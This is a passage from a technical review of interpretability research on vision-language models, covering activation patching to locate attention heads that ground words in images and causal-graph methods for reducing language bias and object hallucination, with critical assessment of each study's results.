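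The experiment with letters provides the best evidence that gaze heads have a distinct role. Copying queries imposes no constant, so a head attends elsewhere only if it would have done so for a different question. Copying the queries of 32 random heads from the same layers never moved the answer to the other panel. Copying those of the 100 heads from the comic strips moved it in 64.2% of cases, less often than with the 32 heads that Gandikota and colleagues had selected by their effect on the answer.

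## Patching activations to find the heads that carry the effect

Researchers use steering and masking to test attention heads they have already chosen. With activation patching, they can test every head in the model in turn to find the ones that carry the effect.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose one photograph shows a red cup and another shows a green cup on the same table. In the clean run, the model receives the first photograph and the question "What colour is the cup?", and the researcher stores the output of every head at every position. In the corrupted run, the model receives the second photograph with the same question and answers "green". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but replaces the output of one head at one position with the stored output from the clean run. All later layers respond to the change. If "red" becomes more likely, the copied output contained information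 about the cup's colour that the later layers could use.

The rise in the probability of "red" is the natural indirect effect through that head. As with steering, this effect shows that the head can change the answer, but not that the head is necessary for producing it.

### Noise in BLIP

Palit and colleagues built the first tool of this kind for a vision-language model. Their score, as described earlier, is the indirect effect divided by the total effect:

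Γ(L, T) = [p(A | patched at L, T) − p(A | corrupted)] / [p(A | clean) − p(A | corrupted)]

A is the correct answer, and L and T are the layer and position of the restored vector.

BLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 577 vectors, and Palit and colleagues multiplied all of them by noise before passing them to the question encoder. They used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80.23% of these correctly, compared with 26.30% of location questions and 3.27% of counting questions, where it tended to write digits instead of words. On average across 200 colour questions, restoring a vector in the question encoder made a large difference only in the last of its 12 layers, where it helped at every word. In the answer decoder, restoring a vector had the strongest effect in the last three layers.

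Palit and colleagues offer two explanations. BLIP may process the image and the words separately until the final layer, or the final layers may override what earlier layers computed. BLIP's design supports the second explanation, because every layer of the question encoder has its own cross-attention to the image. A clean vector restored in layer 4 therefore passes through seven more layers that take in noise, while one restored in layer 11, the last layer, goes straight to the answer decoder.

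### Pairs of images that differ in one concept

Golovanevsky and colleagues object that noise pushes the model's vectors outside the range of normal inputs, and they cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise can produce misleading patching results in language models. They instead use pairs of real images that differ in one concept, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. Other pairs show the same kind of object in two states, such as a modern and an ancient building, or faces with two different emotions.

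Each pair came with a question that named both options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" In separate runs, Golovanevsky and colleagues kept the image and corrupted the text, replacing both options with wrong ones of the same length. For each of the three image collections, they used 500 questions BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP got only 16.1% of the puppy-and-goat questions right, partly because its answer had to match the expected word exactly, so the results for that collection describe a small part of it.

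Restoring the outputs of BLIP's feed-forward modules had the most effect in the middle layers with image pairs, but had an effect only in the last layer with noise on the same questions. When an image generator edited the clean picture to change one element, the resulting pattern closely matched the one from pairs of photographs.

With image pairs, restoring a middle layer helps even though the later layers still attend to the wrong image, so BLIP's design cannot be the whole explanation. Strong noise probably overwhelms the restored information, while a wrong image, such as a picture of a goat, interferes with it less.

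Golovanevsky and colleagues also point out that middle layers matter in text-only models. This is weaker support for their method than the match between photographs and generated edits, because giving the expected result doesn't make a method more reliable.

Photographs of a puppy and a goat also differ in background, light and pose. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, therefore edited only the region that the question was about. They measured the cosine similarity between LLaVA's image-encoder outputs for the original and altered images, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. For questions about colour, their local edits scored 0.92, redrawing the whole picture scored 0.69 and masking scored 0.60. Noise scored between 0.88 at the lowest strength and 0.34 at the highest. Weak noise changes the encoder's output little more than a careful edit does, so large changes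 are mainly a problem with noise strong enough to destroy the answer. The comparison did not include pairs of separate photographs.

### Head functions in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky and colleagues next patched BLIP's cross-attention heads one at a time, at the word for the correct option. Three heads had effects at least two standard deviations above the average in every task.

| Head in BLIP | Corruption that reveals it | Attention pattern |
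|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image and text | From a word to the matching region |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Away from the named object (for faces, away from outlier patches) |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Away from outlier patches and evenly over the rest |

The outlier patches carry little information but receive very high attention, like the sinks described earlier. The layer-3 head also attends to regions that a word doesn't name, such as the mouth for "anger". Patching shows that these three heads affect the answer, but Golovanevsky and colleagues inferred the heads' functions from attention maps. They did not test, for example, whether moving the layer-3 head's attention from the puppy to the grass changes the answer.

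In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching heads at the correct option had almost no effect. The largest average change in the gap between the two options' logits was 0.016. Patching at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer, changed the gap by up to 0.4. Six or seven heads (the paper gives both numbers) had large effects across tasks and under both kinds of corruption. They all shifted attention away from outlier patches and spread it over the rest of the image, without singling out the object. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground words in image regions and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

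The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion about LLaVA. In the knockout studies, visual information in LLaVA often reached the words of the question first and the last position later. A head at the last position can then get the puppy's identity from the word "puppy" without attending to the puppy in the image. At the word itself, several heads in several layers may attend to the puppy in the image. Restoring only one of them would have a small effect because the others would still supply information about the goat.

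### Finding an object and drawing its box

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The models had to either give the coordinates of a box around a named object or identify what was in the picture. Replacing the object's image tokens with an average vector lowered LLaVA-7B's success rate at drawing boxes from 35.3% to 5.9%, while replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1%. So LLaVA's answers about a named object can depend heavily on the tokens from that object's region.

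They also copied tokens from inside an object into the ring around it, and all three models drew larger boxes. They conclude that the object's tokens define its extent, while their arrangement within the object hardly matters. That holds for LLaVA-7B, whose success rate stayed at 35.3% after they shuffled the tokens inside the object, but InternVL's fell from 72.6% to 37.7%.

To find the heads responsible, Schaumlöffel and colleagues paired 50 photographs with versions from which an inpainting program had removed the object. They copied each head's output, at all prompt positions together, from the run with the object (the source run) into the run without it (the base run). They then measured how well the model predicted the answer for the original photograph. Their outcome was perplexity, which is 1 if the model is certain of every word of the correct answer and rises as it becomes less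 certain. The mediation fraction is

MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

If perplexity is 9 without the object, 3 with it and 6 after the patch, the fraction is 3/6 = 0.5, so patching the head closes half the gap. If the patch raises perplexity to 12, the fraction is −3/6 = −0.5.

A negative value means that the patch makes the correct answer less likely. The copied output may indicate a dog where the image tokens show only grass, and later layers may handle this contradiction badly. A small gap between the perplexities with and without the object can also produce a large negative value. If perplexity is 1.3 without the object and 1.2 with it, a patch that raises it to 1.4 gives −1. This is a risk in the classification task, which used questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The three models wrongly answered "yes" for 56% to 70% of the pictures from which the object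 had been removed.

Most heads had fractions near zero, and those with large fractions were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL for both tasks. Blocking attention to the object's tokens identified similar parts of the two networks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that a handful of heads carry nearly the whole effect, but they patched heads one at a time and did not test whether patching the top heads together would restore the answer.

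In LLaVA-7B, the top 50 heads for each task have 20 in common. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three, so the overlap is evidence that the tasks have much in common, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe their heads as largely distinct. Removing the heads ranked highest for classification also made the boxes much worse. This shows that drawing boxes depends on those heads, though the shared heads could account for part of the damage. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models first identify an object and then locate it, but the test doesn't establish that order.

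### From boxes to spatial relations

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to spatial relations, using LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each of the 614 photographs showed two objects, one to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. Qwen chose the correct relation from four options in 96.1% of cases and LLaVA-13B in 40.2%. LLaVA-7B scored 24.8%, no better than guessing.

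In Qwen, replacing the tokens of the first object with an average vector cut the success rate for its box from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation dropped only to 94.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge a relation without locating the objects precisely. However, the replaced tokens still form a uniform area where the object was, so its rough position remains visible. Liu and colleagues also removed only one object at a time, and in a photograph with two objects side by side, the position of the remaining one may be enough to guess where the other was. The experiment therefore supports their claim that precise locations are unnecessary, but it doesn't show how little information about position would be enough.

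For patching, they removed the first object and asked a yes-or-no question about the relation. They computed the mediation fraction from the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In the example with perplexities of 9, 3 and 6, this version gives (ln 9 − ln 6)/(ln 9 − ln 3) = 0.37 instead of 0.5, so the two studies' fractions aren't directly comparable.

The strongest heads in LLaVA-13B were again around layers 11 to 16 for both tasks. In Qwen, the strongest heads for relations were in layers 16 to 20, while the effects for boxes were weaker and more spread out. The top 50 heads for boxes and the top 50 for relations had seven heads in common in LLaVA-7B and three in each of the other models. Qwen has 784 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share about three.

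Removing an object changes whether it is present as well as how it relates to the other object. A head that only detects the object could therefore get a high score for spatial relations. Swapping the two objects would keep both present and change only the relation.

Liu and colleagues also tested what negative fractions mean by switching off the heads with the lowest values. In general, accuracy gradually declined, whereas it should have improved if these heads normally did harm. A negative fraction thus reflects a poor fit between the copied output and the run that receives it, and the same head may be useful in an ordinary run.

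### Position first, features second

Assouel and colleagues avoided the problem of presence by keeping two objects in every image. Their test with swapped objects in Qwen2-VL-7B, described earlier, found heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, that pass on the position of the object the caption has yet to describe. To find the heads that supply its colour, they kept the positions the same and replaced that object with a different one. Copying the output of some heads, mainly in layers 21 to 27, moved the answer towards the new object's colour. Both tests patched only the last token position.

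This suggests that the model first works out where the next object is and then retrieves the features there. The attention maps fit this account. The five strongest position heads attended mainly to the caption's description of the previous object, and the five strongest retrieval heads attended to the image patches of the object the model was about to describe.

Assouel and colleagues found another set of heads when they patched at the caption's first colour word instead. These heads, in layers 15 to 17, mostly attend from a word to the object it describes, apparently retrieving the object's position. The model can use these positions to track which objects the caption has covered. A few of the heads attend to the next object instead, and one of these follows reading order even when the caption does not.

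The intervention on image keys supports the second step. It made the model report the colour of a different object in 93% to 99% of cases in layers 21 to 28, and far less often in earlier layers.

The account may also explain some of the model's mistakes. When objects shared colours and shapes, accuracy fell from 99% to 89% with nine objects and from 79% to 59% with 16. Positions were also less distinct in the model's internal vectors. Assouel and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position in layer 18 with an average from images with more distinct objects. Accuracy rose to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss.

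However, they averaged over images in which the target object was in the same position as in the image being tested. The new vector therefore gave the model information about the target's position, which could help even if the original vector had not been degraded. Making the same replacement in the images with distinct objects would show how much of the gain comes from this information. All of these experiments used drawings of coloured shapes and a single model.

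### Objects, attributes and relations

Wang and colleagues asked whether different heads handle objects, attributes and relations. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, which condenses the image with a cross-attention module before passing it to a language model. Their 12,647 yes-or-no questions covered colours, materials, animals, vehicles, indoor objects, actions and spatial relations. For each question, GPT-4o proposed a change such as "red" to "green", and an image editor applied it to the relevant region. They checked the edits by hand, discarded about 10%, and kept only questions for which the edit changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

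Patching whole layers suggested that both models connect words with the image in roughly layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. At the last position, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential feed-forward layer (layers 16 and 18 in LLaVA, 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP).

To find individual heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, instead of using patching. They called a head positive if this lowered the probability of the correct answer on questions the model had got right, and negative if it raised that probability on questions the model had got wrong. The table shows accuracy after they changed the top ten heads of each kind. Rescaling means amplifying the positive heads and weakening the negative ones.

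| Change | LLaVA, attributes | LLaVA, relations | InstructBLIP, attributes | InstructBLIP, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 83.3% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Remove positive heads | 75.0% | 79.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Remove negative heads | 81.8% | 88.9% | 82.8% | 94.5% |
| Remove ten random heads | 77.5% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 89.5% |
| Rescale both kinds | 82.8% | 90.7% | 84.1% | 95.2% |

Positive heads were mostly specific to one type of question, while some negative heads recurred across all types. In LLaVA, head 11 in each of the last three layers was negative for every type.

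Four of the ten positive heads that Wang and colleagues list for colour in InstructBLIP are also among their ten negative heads, although they describe the two kinds as mutually exclusive. The definitions allow this overlap because they use different questions. A head that strengthens whichever answer the model already favours helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Also, Wang and colleagues measured the gains in the table on the same questions they used to choose the heads. On other question sets, the same rescaling improved LLaVA's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, compared with about five points on the original questions. Some of the improvement therefore generalizes, but much of it is specific to the original questions.

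The results for LLaVA also conflict with the claim that its heads do not ground words in regions. The positive heads placed 83.8% of their attention inside the object's box for questions about animals and 87.0% for questions about actions. For negative heads, the figures were 7.1% and 15.6%. Box size can't explain the difference, even though large boxes collect more attention, because the boxes were the same for both kinds of heads.

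### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used images of implausible scenes to find the heads that control whether a model's answer follows stored knowledge or the image. In one example, the image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model completes the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%. Across 436 such cases with images, the model ranked the word from stored knowledge higher in only 27%.

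Ortu and colleagues found the heads with the logit lens rather than patching. They used it to translate each head's output at the last position into scores for words, then counted how often "moon" scored higher than "sun", or the equivalent for other word pairs. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured stored knowledge and the 20 that most favoured the image. The image-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for the knowledge-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

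Both sets of heads were mostly in the final layers. The method may contribute to this, because the logit lens detects only outputs that already resemble vocabulary words. It would probably miss heads that pass on a position, like those in Qwen2-VL.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues changed their attention weights at the last position. They reduced the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text. The model then preferred the word from stored knowledge in up to 74% of cases. The opposite change lowered this to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, the highest figure was 83%, up from a starting point that the paper gives as both 18% and 24%. Changing 100 random heads made little difference.

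The image-favouring heads also attended most to the parts of the picture that affected the answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the 10% to 30% of patches they attended to most made the model answer from stored knowledge much more often, while removing random patches made little difference. In 20 images tested with Gemma3, these heads typically gave the implausible object 4.4 times as much attention per patch as the background, compared with 0.9 times for random heads.

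Ortu and colleagues believe that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts, because suppressing the heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. But they changed attention only at the last position, and the knockout studies found that LLaVA can answer many short questions when that position has no direct access to the image. The yes-or-no questions may not need these heads, with or without a conflict. Giving the model the same sentence with a picture of a wolf howling at the moon would remove the conflict without changing the task.

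Other work supports the more general finding that a few heads can shift the balance between two sources. Ortu and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues found specific heads that affect whether a model follows the image or a caption that contradicts it. Ortu and colleagues also found that attention layers tend to favour the image, while feed-forward layers tend to favour stored knowledge. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' proposal that attention gathers visual evidence and feed-forward layers contribute more to the final decision.

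### Where the disagreements come from

The table lists the patching results for individual components. It leaves out the heads that Wang and colleagues found by masking and those that Ortu and colleagues found with the logit lens.

| Study and model | Difference between the runs | Positions patched | Location of the main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues, BLIP | Noise on the image | Each question word in turn | Layer 11 of the question encoder |
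| Golovanevsky and colleagues, BLIP | One concept in the image, or the options | Correct option | Heads in layers 0, 3 and 5 |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, LLaVA-7B | One concept in the image, or the options | Last position | Mostly heads in layers 14 to 21 |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues, LLaVA | Object removed | Whole prompt | Heads in layers 11 to 16 |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues, InternVL | Object removed | Whole prompt | Heads in layers 16 to 22 |
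| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL, relations | Object removed | Whole prompt | Heads in layers 16 to 20 |
| Assouel and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | Objects swapped | Colour word in the caption | Heads in layers 15 to 17 |
| Assouel and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | Objects swapped | Last position | Heads in layers 18 to 21 |
| Assouel and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | One object replaced | Last position | Heads in layers 21 to 27 |

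The type of corruption explains the disagreement over BLIP's layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied both noise and image pairs to the same model and questions, and the main effect moved from the last layer to the middle ones.

Equally direct evidence shows that the results depend on the position patched. In LLaVA-7B, moving the patch from the correct option to the last position raised the largest average effect from 0.016 to 0.4, with the same images and questions. In Qwen2-VL, the same object swap revealed heads in different layers at the colour word than at the last position. A list of important heads therefore applies only to the positions the researchers patched.

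Differences in position and task probably explain much of the dispute over grounding. Golovanevsky and colleagues named both options in the question, and in Salazar and colleagues' experiments, listing options this way made Qwen3-VL-4B rely more on the text. Assouel and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues had their models supply a word that wasn't in the prompt. In both studies, heads at the last position attended to the relevant part of the image. LLaVA-NeXT is closely related to LLaVA-1.5, so self-attention in a decoder-only model doesn't rule out heads that ground words in image regions.

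The comparison between BLIP and LLaVA can't isolate the effect of architecture. Golovanevsky and colleagues based BLIP's head functions on the correct option and LLaVA's on the last position, so the comparison varied position as well as type of attention. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the same images, tasks and positions for LLaVA and InternVL, so the difference in layers between these models is better evidence that the model matters. Depth alone doesn't explain that difference, since LLaVA-7B has 32 layers and InternVL has 36. But both models are decoder-only, and they differ in image encoder, language model, training and number of image tokens, any of which could be responsible.

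Two methods can select entirely different heads in the same model. None of the heads that Wang and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B appears among those that Golovanevsky and colleagues identified. Wang and colleagues removed a head's contribution from an ordinary run, while Golovanevsky and colleagues inserted one into a corrupted run. These methods can produce different rankings when other heads compensate for the one removed. The two studies also gave the model different questions. To separate these causes, researchers could give LLaVA-1.5 the same image pairs with and without the options in the question, then patch each head in both directions at the object's name and at the last position.

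## Causal graphs used against language bias and hallucination

The experiments so far mostly aimed to explain a model's answers, but other researchers use the same ideas to correct those answers. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects, and mark one path as harmful. Then they estimate the effect along that path and try to remove it from the output. They usually try to correct answers that follow the language prior and descriptions of objects that are not in the image.

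### Subtracting the effect of the question alone

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) studies models that answer questions about photographs by choosing from a fixed list. In one widely used dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of questions about sports, and "yes" is right for about 90% of questions that begin with "Do you see a". A model trained on such data can score well without using the image.

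Their graph has three arrows into the answer: one from the question, one from the image, and one from the knowledge K that the model computes from both together. They define language bias as the effect of the first arrow. Let Z(q, v, k) be the score of an answer for question q, image v and combined knowledge k, and let an asterisk mark a withheld input. Then

- total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)
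- natural direct effect of the question = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)
- total indirect effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

The third line is the first minus the second, so the score without any input cancels out. The model therefore needs two scores for each answer, one from all its inputs and one from the question alone, and it picks the answer with the largest difference. This difference includes the effect of the image's direct path to the answer as well as the path through K.

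To compute these scores, Niu and colleagues trained three networks side by side: one for the question (score z_q), one for the image (z_v) and one for both (z_k). A network can't process a missing input, so they replaced that network's score with a learned constant c that is the same for every answer. One of their two formulas for combining the scores is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

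Suppose a photograph shows green bananas and the question asks for their colour. The numbers below are made up, with c = 0.

| Answer | Score from question | Score from image and K | Combined score | Combined score, question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | −0.13 | −0.69 | 0.57 |

The ordinary model answers "yellow", but the subtraction selects "green". Niu and colleagues also wanted to keep the useful part of the language prior, such as the fact that a question about colour needs a colour as its answer. The subtraction doesn't guarantee this. If "two" scored −4 from the question and a combined 2 from the image and K, its difference would be 1.89, more than that of "green". The network for K has to give such answers low scores, which it can do because it also receives the question.

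The main test was VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. S-MRL, one of the base models, scored 37.09%. Training it together with the single-input networks and then discarding those networks raised its accuracy to 48.27%, and adding the subtraction raised it further to 55.05%. More than half of the gain came from the joint training. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.39% to 90.61%, but only from 41.60% to 45.61% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. On a dataset whose common answers were similar in training and test, the method lowered S-MRL's accuracy from 63.10% to 60.94%.

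Niu and colleagues also removed the arrow from the image to the answer, along with its network. Across three base models and two combining formulas, this changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The value they used for a missing input mattered far more, and the graph doesn't determine which value is right. S-MRL scored 55.05% with the same constant for every answer, 38.06% with constants that followed the answer frequencies in the training data, and 27.52% with constants learned freely for each answer.

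### Confounding in the training data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, studied how models learn misleading associations from training data. Many training photographs show people riding horses, so a captioning model learns to connect a person and a horse with the word "riding". Given a picture of someone driving a carriage, it may attend to the person and the horse, ignore the carriage and still write "riding". Yang and colleagues attribute this to a confounder, a common cause of the image and the caption. Here the confounder is everyday knowledge, which affects what people photograph and how they describe it. A confounder distorts what the model learns, whereas Niu and colleagues subtracted an effect that their model had already learned.

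Nobody can list all such common causes, so Yang and colleagues used front-door adjustment, a method of Pearl's that doesn't require observing them. It divides the effect of the input X on the output Y into two steps, with the features Z that attention selects in between:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(z | X) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(Y | z, x′)

do(X) means that someone sets the input instead of observing it. The inner sum combines the selected features with other inputs x′, weighting each by how common it is. A person's features then occur with bicycles and mirrors as well as horses, which weakens the learned association.

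Running the model on every combination would take too much computation. Yang and colleagues instead added a second attention module that reads a dictionary of typical feature vectors, which they obtained by clustering the training data. In a transformer that writes captions, the module raised the accuracy of gender words from 82% to 92% and reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 12.1% to 9.7%. In a question-answering transformer, it raised accuracy from 69.82% to 71.27%.

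An ablation shows that the gains don't depend entirely on the content of the dictionary. With a dictionary initialized from random vectors instead of clustered examples, the captioning model kept 1.3 of its 3.2 points of improvement on a standard similarity score, and the question-answering model kept 0.27 of 1.04 points on validation data. Front-door adjustment also requires that the selected features carry the whole effect of the input and that the confounder doesn't influence their selection except through the input, and better captions don't show that either condition holds.

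### Scrambled attention in CausalMM

CausalMM, from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, returns to correcting a trained model. It requires no further training and produces each new token in four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the logits ℓ of the possible next tokens.
2. Replace attention weights in the image encoder, run the model again and record the logits ℓ_V.
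3. Restore the encoder, replace attention weights in the language model and record the logits ℓ_L.
4. Choose the next token using the scores ℓ + γ[(ℓ − ℓ_V) + (ℓ − ℓ_L)], where γ sets the strength of the correction.

Zhou and colleagues replaced attention weights in four ways. Suppose four image patches have weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Random attention draws new weights at random, and uniform attention gives each patch 0.25. Reversed attention subtracts each weight from the largest one, which after rescaling gives 0, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. Shuffled attention assigns the old weights to different patches. They did not shuffle attention in the language model because the order of its tokens carries meaning.

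In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a volcanic island and mentioned boats, a common sight near an ocean. With CausalMM, it instead mentioned a city, which was in the picture. The rule can cause this change because it adds more to the scores of words that depend more on intact visual attention. Suppose "boats" has a logit of 3.0 and "city" 2.8, and scrambling the encoder's attention lowers "boats" to 2.9 and "city" to 1.5. If γ is 1 and only the encoder correction applies, the new scores are 3.1 for "boats" and 4.1 for "city".

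CausalMM improved LLaVA-1.5 by 5.1 to 6.0 points on MSCOCO photographs in POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a picture. The absent objects are random, frequent in the data ("popular"), or likely to occur with the objects shown ("adversarial"). Zhou and colleagues also report gains of up to 164 points on MME, a broad collection of yes/no tasks, and up to 65.3% on a test of language priors. But when GPT-4o graded open-ended answers, the overall score rose only from 84.7 to 85.0. Random attention worked best as a replacement for the model's own attention, and changes to the language model worked best in its early to middle layers.

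In CausalMM's causal graph, the knowledge stored in the model's weights is a confounder of attention and output. Zhou and colleagues justify the correction with back-door adjustment, which compares cases that share the same value of a confounder. But a trained model has the same weights in every run and the researchers set the attention themselves, so the difference between the runs is a causal effect of replacing the attention, even without adjustment. The run with scrambled attention may still not reveal the model's priors, since random attention can also produce disordered features that don't occur in ordinary use.

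The two replacements don't isolate attention from words to the image either. In the encoder, image patches attend to one another before any words are involved. In the language model, the replacement affects attention among words as well as from words to image tokens.

*ViD* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias, has a similar mismatch between its causal graph and the network. It treats an attention mask as deleting arrows from the graph, so that an unobserved cause can no longer influence the output along those paths. The mask does cut the chosen links in the network, but other positions can relay the same information, as the knockout studies found, and associations learned in training can also act through the feed-forward modules.

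### Direct effects by modality

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, use nearly the same graph as Niu and colleagues, with the combined image and text information F as the mediator. They attribute hallucinations to effects of the image or the text that bypass F. However, their formula for the image's natural direct effect is

Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*))

where t is the text, v the image and v\* an altered image. F changes along with the image, so this is the total effect of altering the image. A natural direct effect would hold F fixed, as in Y(t, v, F(t, v\*)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*)).

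Their procedure measures changes in the model's internal vectors rather than calculating either difference in the answer. They record how these vectors change when they mask parts of an image, or when a language model adds false details to a caption, and extract the main direction of change from 50 examples. They get a third direction by comparing a black image with no image. They then add these directions to the model's vectors for every new input. The image direction points from masked images towards intact ones, so adding it should strengthen visual information. This is hard to describe as removing a direct effect of the image.

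On POPE, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7.6 points in LLaVA-1.5 but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the Qwen model, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an older method without a causal graph, did better in all three settings. VCD compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted one.

### Attention to image and text in Owl

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with attention from words to the image. Its method, Owl, has two mediators, the language model's attention to image tokens and its attention to text, including the words already written. Yu and colleagues compare the two by dividing the average attention weight on an image token by the average weight on a text token. This ratio tended to be low for hallucinated words.

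Owl runs the model twice for each token. One run raises attention to the image and lowers attention to the text, and the other does the reverse. The final score is (1 + λ) log p₁ − λ log p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the token's probabilities in the first and second run. The adjustment also depends on each layer's ratio. According to the paper's text, a low ratio triggers a stronger adjustment, but the extra term in the printed formula is negative and would weaken it.

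Yu and colleagues varied the mediators directly. More attention to the image reduced hallucinations and shortened the descriptions, while more attention to the text had the opposite effects. The shorter length may explain the drop in hallucinations, because a shorter description has fewer chances to mention an object that isn't in the image. Their method, Owl, is less open to this explanation. In LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 47.4% with ordinary greedy decoding to 26.2%, while the average length fell only from 108.7 to 98.4. CausalMM's descriptions were shorter than Owl's, with an average length of 87.6, but more of them (35.8%) contained a hallucinated object. All these figures are the best of 20 runs, so they overstate what a typical run would achieve.

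Yu and colleagues score each case +1 if hallucination falls and −1 if it does not, then average the scores. They call this average the total causal effect, but it differs from the total effect defined earlier. An intervention that helps with 60 of 100 images scores 0.2, whether it removes one false object or five from each of those 60 descriptions.

### Separating image and text inside a head

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend this division by splitting each attention head's output into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens. The split is exact because the output is a weighted sum. For every head, they estimate how much the log-probability of the next word would fall without each part. For yes/no questions, they use the lead of "yes" over "no" instead of the log-probability. One ordinary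 run of the model and one gradient calculation give approximate values for all heads.

If the image part of a head lowers the log-probability of "boat" by 0.5 and the text part raises it by 1.2, the two parts conflict and the text part dominates. Cheng and colleagues regard this pattern as typical of hallucination and multiply the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. If the image supports the word and the text opposes it, they use a milder factor between 0.5 and 1. They apply either factor only to the conflicting heads with the smallest relative effect from the image. Because they weaken the text part after softmax, the remaining attention weights don't grow as they do in a knockout.

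In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. Shorter output can't explain this improvement, because the descriptions grew slightly longer, from 93.4 to 98.1, and still mentioned about as many of the objects that were present.

An ablation casts doubt on the diagnosis, though. The table shows what happened when Cheng and colleagues treated only one kind of conflict.

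| Heads treated | Average POPE score | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.37 | 52.8% |
| Both kinds of conflict | 87.71 | 34.2% |
| Only where text supports the word and the image opposes it | 87.47 | 34.7% |
| Only where the image supports the word and text opposes it | 87.31 | 35.2% |

Treating either kind of conflict alone achieved almost the whole gain. If hallucinations came mainly from text overriding visual evidence, the first kind should have mattered much more than the second. Weakening the text part of a few heads may help regardless of the direction in which the text and image parts push. Weakening the text part of random heads would test this.

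The text part is also not purely a language prior, because in the knockout experiments the words of the question often held visual information by the middle layers. If a head gets the colour of a cup from the word "cup", it does so through what Cheng and colleagues call the text route.

### The tendency to answer yes

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, criticise earlier work for treating a drop in hallucinations as proof that a model had paid too little attention to the image. They propose instead that system tokens take attention away from both the image and the question, and that the model then tends to answer "yes". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens come at the start of the prompt and include the text sink and a standard instruction.

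The two explanations lead to different predictions about where to move the attention. Chan and colleagues moved all of one group's attention to another group in the last eight of 32 layers. The table shows results on HallusionBench, a set of difficult yes/no questions, 42.17% of which have "yes" as the correct answer.

| Intervention | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.64% | 89.80% |
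| Remove attention to system tokens without replacing it | 45.74% | 89.27% |
| Move attention from question to image | 47.21% | 83.39% |
| Move attention from system tokens to image | 51.52% | 65.82% |
| Move attention from system tokens to question | 58.04% | 39.12% |

The interventions in the last two rows move the same amount of attention, but moving it to the question helps more than moving it to the image. The same pattern held on four other datasets, which is good evidence that a lack of attention to the image is not the only cause.

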